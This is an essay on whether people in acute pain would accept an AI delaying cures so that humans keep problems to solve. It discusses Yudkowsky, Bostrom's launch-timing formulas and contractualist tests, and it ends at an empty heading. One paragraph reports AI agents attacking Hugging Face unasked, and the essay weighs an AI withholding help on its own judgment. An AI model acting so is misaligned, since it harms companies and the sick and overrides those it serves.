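# Would people in acute suffering accept delayed relief so that humans keep problems to solve?

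## What would people who suffer be asked to accept?

If an AI system could cure most diseases and end hunger, people would benefit enormously, but some would lose the work that gives their lives a purpose. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, Lederman (2026) quotes Bill Gates asking what purpose humans would have after solving problems like hunger and disease. Some writers on advanced AI have argued that such a system should leave many problems to humans, because life would lack challenge if every problem were already solved. The people harmed by this would mostly be those who have the problems now: the very ill, people in chronic pain, the poor, and people living with violence.

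Suppose a woman of forty has a nerve disease that leaves her in severe pain every day. An AI system could find the cure this year, or it could leave the search to human scientists, who would find the same cure in ten years. The cure would be safe and cheap, and there would be enough for everyone. If the search is left to humans, she will spend about 3,650 more days in pain. In exchange, a few thousand researchers, possibly none of whom have the disease, will get to work on a hard problem that matters.

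Her pain is a case of acute suffering, meaning severe present suffering from disease, pain, poverty or violence that the person wants to end. A marathon runner also hurts, but wouldn't want a ride to the finish. Leaving the search to the scientists gives her delayed relief, meaning help that someone could give now but gives later or withholds. The delay protects human challenge, the value people find in solving hard, real problems by their own effort. That value is reasonable, but the problem being left for people to solve here is someone's pain.

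### Why leave problems to humans at all?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, shows the reasoning most clearly in *Free to Optimize* (2009), part of a series of essays on what would make a very good future worth living in. He describes living by one's own strength as steering one's own future, imperfectly, while still understanding how one's actions connect to what happens next. On his account, help is another agent steering that future in roughly the same direction. Human helpers aren't powerful enough to control the future very precisely, so they leave the person they are helping some room to steer, but an agent far more intelligent than a human might leave none.

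Yudkowsky sees two ways for this to go wrong. Help can be so strong that the good outcome no longer depends on the person's choices. Or people can come to believe that help is so reliable that they stop trying, as some children with hundred-million-dollar trust funds do, though he grants that not every child who gets too much help ends up this way. A superintelligence might be able to pretend convincingly that its help is unreliable, but he rejects this because people want to actually steer their lives and would not settle for believing that they do.

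In his worked example, an AI has the goal that you make at least $1,000,000. It forecasts that you will make $999,750 if left alone, so it gives you $250. Measured in dollars, 99.975% of the million is your own doing. But if you had decided to do nothing all year, the AI would have forecast that too and given you the full million.

If you earn *e* dollars by yourself, the AI that tops you up leaves you with whichever is larger, *e* or $1,000,000, so your work makes no difference to the total when *e* is below a million. An AI that instead gives you a flat $1,000,000 leaves you with $1,000,000 + *e*, so every dollar you earn adds a dollar to the total. If you earn $999,750, you finish with $1,999,750. The second AI gives you four thousand times as much as the first, which adds only $250, and leaves you with more control over how things turn out.

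That result is odd enough that Yudkowsky has a sceptic in the essay attack it. If the generous AI had been aiming at exactly $1,999,750 all along, the objection would return, even though every visible event would be the same. The person being helped would then care about the algorithm inside the helper, which seems strange. A reader commenting under *Free to Optimize* offered what looks like a better account, that what matters is what the AI would have done if you had done more or less work. The two formulas above capture this without requiring anyone to look inside the AI.

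Yudkowsky's positive proposal follows from the same idea. He observes that people don't pray to gravity, because gravity doesn't adjust to anyone's needs; they learn how it works and build aeroplanes. So a powerful AI might help by giving people a world with better rules that are stable and simple enough to learn, and then not interfering. He presents this as a minimum that any rival proposal should match, and says it may not be the best way to help.

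The proposal does not require anyone to stay ill. Better rules could include one that nerves do not misfire for decades. In an earlier paper, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) gave the fact that people age, sicken and die as an example of a present background rule he would like to see reversed.

### The cancer exemption

The sceptic in *Free to Optimize* argues that the other speaker must care only about what works. He replies that sometimes he does. If he were trying to cure cancer, he would not care how he did it, or whether he or the AI did it, as long as someone cured it. He objects to strong help only with problems where the process of solving them is part of what he wants.

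The person who says this would like to find the cure himself, but he gives up his claim to that challenge. No patient appears in the dialogue, and it would be surprising if a patient insisted on the longer route.

The exemption seems deliberate, because Yudkowsky (2009) repeats it in more general form in *Higher Purpose*. There he says that a friendly superintelligence's job is to fix every fixable problem where an immediate fix matters more than a fix by our own efforts. He then asks whether altruists would run out of victims, and an imagined altruist replies that he would rather step in front of a train than ask for more victims. In the comments, a reader quoted a passage from Egan's science fiction story *Border Guards* (1999) about a future with no more Gandhis or Mandelas. The passage says that some great leaders might have kept humanity miserable as a backdrop for heroism, but that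 "the down-trodden themselves had better things to do."

Yudkowsky defends some pain, but his defence doesn't extend to suffering like that of the woman with the nerve disease. In *Serious Stories*, Yudkowsky (2009) leans towards a future that keeps burned fingers and broken hearts but removes the pain that "grinds down and destroys a mind", along with sorrows such as starvation and AIDS. He admits that he hasn't lived it both ways. In the 2004 paper, he guesses at humanity's extrapolated volition, which is what people would want if they knew more, thought better and were more as they wish to be. His guess is that they would want an AI to give civilisation "emergency first aid" but would not want it to do humanity's work.

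Lederman, a philosopher who admits to fits of dread about automation, still calls it a strange narcissism to bemoan the end of other people's disease and need because you lose the chance to be a hero. He argues that Alexander Fleming's life would be no worse if an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years earlier, since what counted was the suffering Fleming ended. Lederman finds the loss of service harder to dismiss, because he thinks that meeting other people's needs is good in itself and that a world with no needed work would have lost something.

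When a problem is as severe as this woman's, these two writers' argument gives almost no reason to make her wait. But it is unclear where the exemption stops. The test in *Higher Purpose* is whether fixing a problem now matters more than fixing it ourselves, and somebody has to judge that. Constant severe pain is an easy case. Back pain that allows four good hours a day is harder, and so is poverty that leaves a family fed but stuck. A healthy person and the person with back pain may well disagree about which of these cases are exempt.

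The problems that qualify for the exemption also tend to be the ones that give the people working on them the strongest sense of purpose. If all of them are exempted, the challenges left for humans will be milder. Yudkowsky accepts this. In *Higher Purpose* he says that altruists would have to get used to a world without problems so urgent that it doesn't matter who solves them, and that they would still have friends, family, truth, art and freedom to care about. Someone who doesn't find that list enough has a reason to regret the cure, but would need a much stronger reason to withhold it.

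The measure from the money example can also be applied to the patient herself, though Yudkowsky does not do this. On a bad day her plans make little difference because the pain determines what happens, so her outcomes already depend only weakly on her choices. Like the flat million, a cure would raise her starting point and leave everything after that to her. By the essay's own standard, she would steer more of her life. The researchers' choices would stop mattering, since the disease would end this year whatever they did in the laboratory. Delay therefore takes control over a whole life from one person to preserve other people's control over a research project, which looks like a bad trade even for someone who cares only about control.

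The worry about reliable help is harder to answer because it concerns habits that outlast any single cure. A society that gets its medicine from a machine may stop training people who could have found it themselves. The fear that the machine will one day break and nobody will know any pharmacology is serious, but it is about safety. If the fear is only that reliable help will weaken people's characters, then delaying relief makes patients suffer longer to improve the characters of others.

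### Waiting for challenge and waiting for anything else

Challenge-based delay is delay whose only purpose is to preserve human challenge. Most delay in medicine and aid has other causes. Regulators hold back a drug because it might harm people, patients wait for a kidney because there are too few, and most dementias have no known cure. A simple test for challenge-based delay is whether the person recommending the wait would still recommend it if the help were safe, plentiful and known to work. Many people who want AI to go slowly would not, since they were worried about the danger.

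Ill people often accept waiting for a treatment to be made safer, but this is very little evidence that they would accept waiting so that humans keep problems to solve. A patient who waits through years of drug trials gets a smaller chance that the drug kills her. The woman in the example might care that humans found the cure, as some people care who first climbed a mountain, but her own treatment would be no better for it. Refusals would be stronger evidence. If ill people refuse a wait that they understand is partly for their own protection, we would expect them to refuse one that only keeps other people's work interesting.

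It also matters what the AI system does in the meantime, because "leaving problems to humans" can describe quite different policies.

The system might withhold help altogether, so that the woman gets her cure when the scientists succeed, in year ten.

The system might instead slow its help, giving the scientists hints that keep the work hard but not hopeless. Suppose they then solve the problem in four years. That is much better than ten, but she still spends about 1,460 days in pain that the system could have prevented, for the same reason as before, which is to leave humans a problem to solve.

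Or it might help her now and leave the remaining work to humans. She gets the cure this year. Scientists then study why it works and what it reveals about nerves, while doctors and nurses look after the people who are recovering. Anyone who wants a hard problem can pick one that no patient needs solved. She gives up nothing, because her relief isn't delayed, and someone who defends human challenge only in this sense doesn't disagree with her.

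The scientists might still be dissatisfied, because they would know that the machine already had the answer, and working towards an answer that exists may feel like doing textbook exercises. Lederman's Fleming example suggests that the understanding would still be worth having and the pleasure of working it out would still be real. But the scientists would lose the knowledge that someone gets better because of them, and they could regain it only if someone still needed rescuing. So a defender of human challenge who finds helping the patient now unacceptable, and insists on slowing or withholding the cure, has to say that the need itself is worth preserving, which Yudkowsky and Lederman both decline to say.

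### What would count as her agreement?

A defender of delay might reply that the woman would agree to wait if someone put it to her properly. This could mean at least three things, and some of them can be true while others are false.

Acceptance could mean that a person who is suffering actually endorses the delay. She is told plainly that relief would come ten years later, and why, and she says yes or no.

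Accepting the delay could mean being glad afterwards that it happened, which is called retrospective endorsement. A patient cured in year eleven might say that the wait made her who she is, or that she is proud to belong to a species that beat the disease by itself. People do say things like this about hard times. But only patients who live to year eleven can say it, and by then they can no longer refuse the wait.

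Or it could mean idealised endorsement, where someone replaces her actual wishes with those of a better-informed, clearer-headed version of her. This is called idealisation, and extrapolated volition is one form of it. This kind of agreement is the easiest to claim on her behalf, because the improved version of her is hypothetical and can't object.

A person who is suffering might reject the delay today and accept it in year eleven, while two philosophers disagree about what an improved version of her would say. A defender of delay who switches from one of these answers to another mid-argument can make a refusal look like consent.

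The direct way to find out whether people in acute suffering would accept delayed relief is to ask them. A fair survey would tell them that the relief exists, is safe, and could reach them now. It would also tell them how long they would wait, and that the only reason for the wait is to leave other people something hard to do. If the survey left out safety or supply, people would be judging risk or fairness in a queue instead. Yudkowsky's essays do not draw on any such survey or on interviews with patients. Most of what ill, poor or displaced people have said about waiting concerns other situations, such as an untested drug or a limited budget, and its relevance here depends on which of the survey's conditions were missing.

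## How unequal is the cost of waiting?

Even without such a survey, we can work out what people would lose by waiting, and some would lose far more than others. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) asks when people alive today should want superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) if it might cure them and might also kill them.

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with advanced coronary disease. Without surgery, the patient might live several more months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. Surgery could kill them on the operating table or give them many healthy years. It might make sense to wait for a more skilful surgeon, but the disease continues in the meantime. Bostrom argues that going without superintelligence isn't safe either, since about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, or 62 million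 a year. But death counts are a poor measure of acute suffering, because they leave out people in severe pain who will live another thirty years.

It would be strange to ask the heart patient to accept challenge-based delay. The hospital would be postponing the operation so that its trainees could work out for themselves how to do it, even though the surgeon is ready and won't become more skilled.

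### When is the gamble worth taking?

In the simplest version of the model, people either launch superintelligence now or never launch it. Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left. If the launch goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. When the chance of catastrophe is *x*, launching gives (1 − *x*) × 1,400 expected years, and never launching gives 40. Launching therefore gives more expected years as long as *x* is below about 97%.

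The general rule also counts how good the years are. Launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy, which weights each year by its quality, if:

risk of catastrophe < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ is the mortality hazard (the yearly death rate) before the launch, and m₁ is the hazard after a successful launch. The quality of a year of life is q₀ before the launch and q₁ after it. In the case above, m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1,400. If life gets longer but no better, q₀ and q₁ cancel out, and the limit is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If life also becomes twice as good, the limit rises to 98.6%.

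The same rule gives different limits to different people, although the following figures are not Bostrom's. Someone with two years to live should accept a risk of up to 99.9% for a chance at 1,400 years, barely above the average person's limit. The gap is much wider when success brings fewer years. If it brings a life expectancy of only 60 years, the average person should accept a risk of up to 33%, and the person with two years left up to 97%.

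Bostrom allows only positive values for q₀. The model therefore leaves out the people for whom waiting is worst, those whose pain is so bad that they would rather skip the time before relief.

### What a delay has to buy

Bostrom then lets the launch date vary. Waiting has a point in this version because safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe over time, while people go on dying of other things. The wait that gives the most expected years of life is:

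(1/r) × ln[ p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

In this formula, p₀ is the risk of catastrophe today, r is the rate at which safety work shrinks it, and ln is the natural logarithm. If the part in square brackets is 1 or less, the best wait is zero. For most starting points, the best wait is a few years at most. The longest waits come from high risks that fall at a moderate pace, because a long wait is unnecessary when safety progress is very fast and pointless when it is very slow.

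If the risk today is 50% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, then under the formula someone with 40 years left should want to wait a little over nine years, while someone with two years left should want the launch today. The second person has less than a 1% chance of living to the first person's preferred date.

These two people are in conflict, but the delay gives both of them something they want. If the help is already safe, p₀ is zero and the best waiting time is zero for both. The model therefore does not support delaying help so that people keep problems to solve. It would do so only if waiting made later life better, and Bostrom's formula has no term for this.

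### Who should want relief sooner?

Bostrom concludes that, other things equal, people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should prefer earlier dates than comfortable, secure people. The old and the sick may not live to take the gamble later, when the odds are better. People with a poor quality of life have less to lose if it fails and more to gain if it works.

Impatience also affects the two groups differently. People who care less about the distant future will usually accept a longer wait, because centuries of extra life count for less to them. But Bostrom finds that impatience can favour an earlier launch if life afterwards would be much better than life now, since every year of waiting postpones the improvement. That improvement is likely to be largest for people in acute suffering.

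If policymakers give extra weight to gains for the worst-off, as prioritarians think they should, the best wait for society as a whole gets shorter. Bostrom argues that this applies to poor countries too, even though their populations are younger. He notes that life expectancy at birth can be over 25 years lower in the poorest countries than in the richest. The gap is smaller, but still there, when one counts the years that people of all ages have left.

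The view that a life is more or less full at seventy is a bigger threat to Bostrom's conclusion. If it is right, the old would gain little from more years, the young would have the most to lose from a failed launch, and longer waits would look better. Bostrom thinks this view confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it, and he cites a study of hospitalised patients over 80, most of whom would give up very little time for better health. Even if he is wrong, the objection has less force for someone in pain, because relief would improve the years she already expects to have.

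These claims are about people's interests, and Bostrom warns in a footnote that what people say they want may differ from these. An old person with a beloved grandchild may prefer a slower timeline. People also disagree about how dangerous AI is, and some care about future generations, misjudge their own interests, or say what sounds respectable. So we can use the model to show that a dying patient has more to lose from waiting, but not that she would refuse to wait.

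He also worries about who chooses the date. If the people in charge are never very old or very sick, waiting a few more decades will always suit them. By the time the date arrives, a new group of fairly healthy people may be in charge, with its own reasons to postpone.

### The price of five years

We can easily calculate the harm of a delay that doesn't improve safety if we still assume that each person's mortality hazard stays constant. These calculations are not Bostrom's. The chance of dying within *t* years is 1 − e^(−mt), where *m* is one divided by the person's life expectancy. With a five-year delay, someone who expects to live 40 more years has about a 12% chance of dying before relief comes, and someone who expects to live two more years has about a 92% chance.

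This comparison assumes that the waiting time is worth nothing to either person and that life after relief is equally long whenever it begins. The first person has a 0.88 probability of reaching relief, so to break even, her life after it must be 1/0.88, or about 1.13, times as good as it would be after immediate relief. The second has a 0.08 probability, so hers must be about 12 times as good. Each year of waiting must therefore make later life about 2.5% better for the first person and about 65% better for the second. If life after relief lasts 1,400 years, giving the waiting years full value hardly changes these figures.

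Someone might well think that having hard problems to work on makes a life 13% better, but it is difficult to imagine what could make a life 12 times as good. An improvement also counts only if it depends on the wait, which it doesn't if people could find equally good challenges after the relief arrives.

Assuming that each person's risk of death stays constant over time probably makes the two people look more alike than they are. A healthy person expected to live another 40 years has much less than a 12% chance of dying in the next five, because most people in that group die in old age.

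The woman with the nerve disease is in pain but isn't dying of it. Suppose she has 40 years left with or without the cure, and a year in pain is worth a third as much as a year without pain. On the same assumptions, she has a 22% chance of dying during a ten-year wait for the cure. She can expect to spend nearly nine years in pain, and to make up for that, her life after the cure would have to be about 1.19 times as good as if she had been cured immediately. That is a much smaller multiple than the dying patient's, but that figure holds only if good years later can make up for terrible years now at a fixed rate, which someone in severe pain may well deny.

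### Does the model leave out what people care about?

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's model counts only people alive now. If future generations don't count, human extinction looks much less bad, since everyone alive would have died anyway. Häggström also accuses Bostrom of setting the paper up so that policymakers may read it as advice while he can describe it as a calculation.

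Bostrom says that his analysis supports no particular policy by itself. He has also told critics that he wouldn't endorse this view all things considered, but that it is worth working out separately as one part of a fuller view. Working out one part at a time is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but a paper that calls surgery the right analogy will sound like a recommendation to many readers.

This dispute matters less when the reason for delay is to keep problems for humans to solve. If the help is safe, launching it early puts no future generation at risk. Future generations would also gain few problems to solve from a ten-year delay, since scientists would have cured the disease before most of them were born. Leaving the problem for them would mean keeping people ill for much longer.

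Häggström also complains that the model measures well-being and mostly ignores what people want. He doubts that an average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He wants consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence, and calls it shockingly elitist that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. Other critics have similarly objected that the planner in the surgery analogy seems to pick the date of the operation without asking the patient.

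Critics have also pointed out that people want their children to be happy and want to live in a world they understand, and Bostrom accepts that people have such preferences. He argues that the effects of caring about family roughly cancel out, because the old care about the young and the young care about the old. The wish to live in a world one understands is harder to set aside, and it is close to what defenders of human challenge have in mind. The formula does not rule out that a very ill person wants this too, so it would be a mistake to treat the zero wait as her answer.

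If launching superintelligence without asking people is elitist, so is making sick people wait for relief without asking them, whether or not their refusal to wait should settle the matter.

For the poor, the most serious objection to an early launch is that the benefits may never reach them. Some critics expect powerful people to use AI to dominate everyone else, perhaps leaving them in conditions worse than death. The model does not include this outcome. Bostrom notes that the countries and people who build the technology might gain more from it, but he leaves that question outside his paper. A poor person who expects to get nothing has no reason to want an early launch. She might reasonably ask for a delay until someone guarantees her a share, but her reason would be fairness rather than a wish to keep problems for humans to solve.

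### What if the cures come slowly?

All of this assumes that relief arrives as soon as the AI does, which many people who work in medicine doubt. The news outlet Transformer describes why the success of AlphaFold, an AI system from DeepMind, may be hard to repeat. AlphaFold could predict the shapes of the proteins in the human body because biologists had spent decades building a clean set of examples and already knew how to check the answers. But cancer is more than 200 different diseases, and much of the data that would explain them doesn't exist yet. Researchers have to collect it from living bodies, so they can't gather it faster than those bodies age and sicken.

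Trials are slow for a similar reason. To learn whether a treatment keeps people free of cancer for five years, researchers have to wait five years. They could instead measure an early sign in the blood, but they need long trials to learn which signs are reliable. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that trials might take one year once AI designs better drugs. Ruxandra Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, calls this idea flawed and says that the main barriers are rarely a lack of intelligence. Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, argues in the Center for Humane Technology's *Why superintelligence won't cure cancer* that companies are using a false promise to justify a dangerous race.

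If they are right, delaying AI harms patients less. The table extends the earlier calculations to show each person's chance of living to see the cure if the AI arrives now and if it arrives in five years.

| Years from AI to cure | Person with 40 years left | Person with two years left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100%, falling to 88% | 100%, falling to 8% |
| 1 | 98%, falling to 86% | 61%, falling to 5% |
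| 5 | 88%, falling to 78% | 8%, falling to 0.7% |
| 10 | 78%, falling to 69% | 0.7%, falling to 0.06% |

When the cure takes five years or more, the delay lowers the dying person's chance of living to see it by fewer percentage points than the healthier person's. Her drop is smaller because her chance was already low without the delay, and in every row she still loses 92% of that chance.

Slow science reduces the harm of delaying AI, but not the harm of withholding a cure that already exists. If the AI could provide the treatment for the woman's nerve disease this year, the slow research is already done. Hungry people don't have to wait for slow science either, because food doesn't need a five-year trial.

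Patients might also get help without superintelligence. Readers of Planned Obsolescence's *The costs of caution*, an essay on what people lose when AI slows down, replied that curing cancer doesn't require AI that can do everything humans can. Bostrom estimates that if the rate of age-related decline were about to fall by 90% within five years, humanity could wait 50 years for superintelligence with no more risk of death than a wait of under ten years carries now. So anyone who wants humans to have a long time before superintelligence arrives has a good reason to want the sick cured first.

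### The slowdown calls of 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons, both about safety. AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. He thought an extra year or two spent on making AI systems do what people intend could greatly reduce the danger.

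In the essay, Amodei presents patients as a reason for urgency. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. In a November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls starting out as a biologist looking for treatments and gives the benefits of AI as one reason not to stop development altogether.

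The delays under discussion range from 14 days to many years. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, Anthropic postponed the training of its next leading model by at least six weeks. It also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new model to research the abilities of later ones, and Amodei proposed a legal wait of 60 to 90 days before a model could build its own successor without human involvement. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown.

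If relief were delayed by six weeks, the person with 40 years left would have a 0.3% chance of dying in that time, and the person with two years left would have a 6% chance. If it were delayed by two years, the chances would be 5% and 63%. A delay in training need not delay cures by the same amount, but some patients could still die because of a slowdown that most people would barely notice. In return, those patients and everyone else would face a smaller risk of catastrophe.

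Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, carries a mutation that gives her about a one in four chance of breast cancer. Transformer reports that she has written she would "wait a little longer for a cure", even if waiting meant losing her fertility. Her reasons are that she wants society to approach AI more carefully and doesn't want to lose "the things that make cancer worth curing". The first reason is mostly about safety, though the second could include keeping problems for humans to solve. But Pierson doesn't have cancer, so she isn't speaking as someone in acute suffering.

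## May people who are not suffering choose the wait for them?

Pierson was writing about a cure that she might need herself. A rule delaying the cure would also apply to women who already have breast cancer, and most of the people who would make or benefit from the rule don't have the disease. That alone doesn't make the rule wrong, because people often have to accept burdens for each other's sake. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon offers a test of which burdens people may impose on one another, and his best-known example is about a man waiting for relief.

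### The man in the transmitter room

Equipment in the transmitter room of a television station has fallen on Jones's arm. It has crushed his hand and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks. To free him, his rescuers would have to switch off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that millions of people are watching. The match has an hour left, and his injury won't get worse in that time. His rescuers could free him now or wait until the match ends.

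Scanlon thinks the TV station should free Jones from his painful electric shocks now, rather than wait an hour for the match to end, however many people are watching. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, leaves out the hour when he retells the story. But the hour makes this a case of delayed relief, because Jones will get help either way and the only question is when.

Under Scanlon's test, a principle is wrong if someone it burdens could reasonably reject it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that a person who objects to a burden must also consider what the alternatives would do to others. If every alternative would put a heavier burden on somebody else, a reasonable person drops the objection.

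Jones objects to an hour of electric shocks, and a viewer objects to missing fifteen minutes of football. Once she learns about the shocks, the viewer can't reasonably insist on the match. There may be millions of viewers, but each can complain only about her own loss, which is at most fifteen minutes of football. So we compare Jones's complaint with one viewer's at a time, and his is always stronger.

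What a person could reasonably refuse may differ from what she does refuse. Jones might be too polite to object, but leaving him there would still be wrong. Someone else might object to every rule that inconveniences him, but those rules could still be acceptable. Scanlon asks what people in a given position generally have reason to want. His test therefore can't predict how patients would answer a survey, but we can use it to ask whether healthy people could justify the wait to them.

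The woman with the nerve disease would wait ten years instead of an hour. She objects to about 3,650 days of severe pain, while a researcher objects to losing the search for the cure. If those are the two strongest complaints, hers easily takes priority, even if four thousand researchers share the other one.

### Is human challenge worth more than a football match?

A defender of delay can fairly object that the football match example understates what people who are not suffering could lose. Missing part of a match spoils an evening, but a scientist who has spent thirty years on one disease might lose the work that organised her life and might never find anything to replace it.

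Scanlon's principle of rescue leaves some room for choosing the wait. He holds that it is wrong not to make a slight or even moderate sacrifice that would prevent something very bad from happening to someone. Giving up one research problem while thousands remain is probably a moderate sacrifice, but giving up one's whole purpose in life is a greater one. The philosopher Elizabeth Ashford has argued that the same reasoning leads to a stricter principle requiring even great sacrifices, such as giving up most of one's income. Many contractualists resist this because it would leave people no room for projects of their own. Most of us don't think it is wrong to go to the cinema with money that could have saved a life.

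But the cinemagoer would be delighted if someone else paid for the rescue. With the nerve disease, that help is already available. The AI would do all the work, and the scientist could keep her salary, her laboratory and her evenings. Nobody is asking her to help, and she would have to ask for the help to stop if she wanted to leave the problem for humans, so the worry that morality demands too much of helpers doesn't apply to her.

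Delay also differs from Jones's case in a way that makes it look worse. The scientist needs her patients to stay ill, because she can't rescue people who have already recovered. The football fans have no such need for Jones to be in pain. If he got free by himself, they would see the whole match and would probably be glad for him.

The doctrine of double effect holds that using someone's harm as a means is worse than causing the same harm as a side effect. Philosophers who accept it would probably think delay is worse because it uses patients' suffering to give other people problems to solve. Scanlon rejects the doctrine because he thinks a person's intentions don't bear directly on whether an act is permissible. He can still reach a similar result, because under his test people can object to how a rule treats them as well as to how much it hurts them. A rule that assigned burdens by race,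 for example, would be worse than a lottery that assigned the same burdens at random. A patient could likewise say that delay treats her illness as a resource for other people. Someone waiting for a kidney doesn't have this complaint, because nobody wants her kidneys to fail.

One might think it better in itself for humanity to cure its own diseases, even if no individual's life goes better as a result. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) explains that contractualists exclude impersonal reasons of this kind when they decide what people may reasonably reject. Someone who finds a self-reliant humanity noble may regard that as a defect in the theory, but they would then have to tell the woman to stay in pain for something that benefits nobody.

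### Adding up small gains

Utilitarians would add up everyone's gains and losses instead of comparing people one by one. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that 10,000 people have the nerve disease. Ten years of delay would mean 36.5 million days of pain in total. If only 4,000 researchers gain from the delay, each would need a benefit large enough to outweigh 25 years of that pain, which no job could provide. But suppose all eight billion people alive would take a little pride in a cure that humans had found without help. Then delay would produce the better total if each person's pride outweighed about seven minutes of the pain.

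Some people might well value the achievement that highly, so it matters a lot whether we may add up different people's small gains at all. Rüger quotes C. S. Lewis's point that if two people in a room each have a toothache, nobody feels twice the pain. Likewise, nobody would feel eight billion people's worth of pride, whereas the woman would experience every one of her 3,650 days.

Refusing to add up benefits to different people also has a problem. Derek Parfit imagines that a woman called Blue and a great many other people each face 100 days of pain. A doctor can spare Blue all of hers or spare everybody ten days. If we compare people one by one, Blue has the most to gain, so the doctor should treat only her, a conclusion Parfit calls clearly false. He suggests that people have stronger claims the worse off they are. Blue starts no worse off than the others, so she gets no priority. The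 nerve patient does, because she is much worse off than the researchers and nearly everyone who would feel proud. But Parfit's suggestion leaves open how much priority she gets, and she would need a lot to outweigh the claims of eight billion people.

Alex Voorhoeve, another philosopher, defends a middle position. He holds that small claims can together outweigh a large one only if each person with a small claim could decently put it ahead of a stranger's large one. Someone might decently save her own arm rather than a stranger's life, so saving enough arms might outweigh saving a life. But hardly anyone could decently leave a stranger in severe pain for ten years in order to feel proud of the species, so on this view the eight billion small gains cannot be added together to outweigh that pain. This seems the most sensible of these positions, because it lets a doctor help many people in pain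 before one person in slightly worse pain, without letting the football audience's claims outweigh Jones's.

### Does it matter that nobody knows yet who will fall ill?

The best argument for delay under Scanlon's test may be that people could make the choice before anyone knows who will fall ill. If 10,000 of eight billion people will develop the disease, each person's risk is one in 800,000. Many people might accept so small a risk in exchange for living in a world with real problems to solve, since they already accept larger risks to drive to work.

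Contractualists disagree about whether they may reason this way. Some judge a rule ex post, by how it turns out for the person it hurts most, while others judge it ex ante, by the prospects it gives each person beforehand. James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, describes a problem with each view. If people can object after the fact, it becomes hard to justify the risks in most public policy. Allowing driving, for instance, will lead to somebody's death, and that person's complaint is stronger than the complaint of anyone inconvenienced by a ban. If people can object only beforehand, it is unclear how the theory differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Scanlon took the ex post view in 1998 but later changed his mind, crediting an early version of Frick's argument for the ex ante view in *Contractualism and social risk* (2015).

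Rüger retells Frick's main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. A crippling vaccine would save them all but leave each with one paralysed leg. A risky vaccine would give every child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. A selective vaccine would save 999,000 children and do nothing for the other 1,000, whose names the doctors already know.

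About 1,000 children would die with either the risky or the selective vaccine, so someone judging after the fact would choose the crippling vaccine over both. Frick prefers the risky vaccine because it gives every child the best prospects. If full health scores 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, each child's expected score is 9.99 with the risky vaccine and 8 with the crippling one. But he would choose the crippling vaccine over the selective one, because the selective vaccine gives the 1,000 named children no chance of surviving.

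The woman with the nerve disease is in the same position as the named children. She is already ill, so delay would certainly mean years of pain for her, and on Frick's view her complaint counts in full. The argument from small risks can apply only to people who fall ill later.

Even if people who are not suffering chose to delay relief, they would have to stick to that rule once they could see who was suffering because of it. Frances Kamm imagines a city that lets its ambulances speed because this saves five patients for every pedestrian it kills. Many people accept that policy but reject a rule that forbids a driver to brake for the pedestrian in front of her, even if the five patients inside would die if she braked. Withholding a finished cure is like refusing to brake, except that it wouldn't save any patients.

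Steuwer would give a full complaint even to some people who don't know that they will fall ill. In an example he takes from Michael Otsuka, a government can avert a disaster only by releasing one of two hazards. The first will cause a man in Florida to lose his leg. The second is a dust that will kill the one person among forty million Californians who has a certain genetic predisposition. As far as anyone knows, each Californian faces a tiny risk. But the person with the predisposition already exists and is certain to die if the dust is released, and Steuwer thinks her complaint shouldn't be weaker because we don't know who she is. He would treat it as weaker if a truly random wheel picked the victim after the decision. Huntington's disease is like the dust, because the people who will develop it already carry the gene, while a future road accident is more like the wheel.

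Rüger thinks contractualists shouldn't adopt Frick's view. He imagines a villain holding 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of which is weaker than the rest. The villain will shoot either at the weak box, killing the hostage inside, or at the other 25, whose glass will stop the bullets but leave each hostage disfigured, at 9.5 on a scale where full health is 10. If you can see who is in the weak box, then on Frick's view you should save her. If the boxes are painted over so that you can't see who is in which, every hostage has better prospects when the villain shoots at the weak box (an expected 9.62 rather than 9.52), so on Frick's view you should let her die. It is hard to see why painting the boxes should make that difference. By the same logic, a government could make delay easier to justify by closing the clinics that diagnose the disease, so that people can't find out whether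 they have it.

In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms people end up with and the risks they live with. Healthy people would then also have a complaint against delay, since each would live with a risk that the cure would have removed.

The bet also gets worse as the policy covers more problems. Each person has only a small risk of getting one rare disease, but writers who want to leave problems to humans usually mean many problems. A person who escapes the nerve disease may well get cancer, dementia or arthritis. Over a lifetime, most people could expect to need at least one of the withheld cures. They would also have more problems to choose from, but nobody can work on more than a few.

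### King and the other man's timetable

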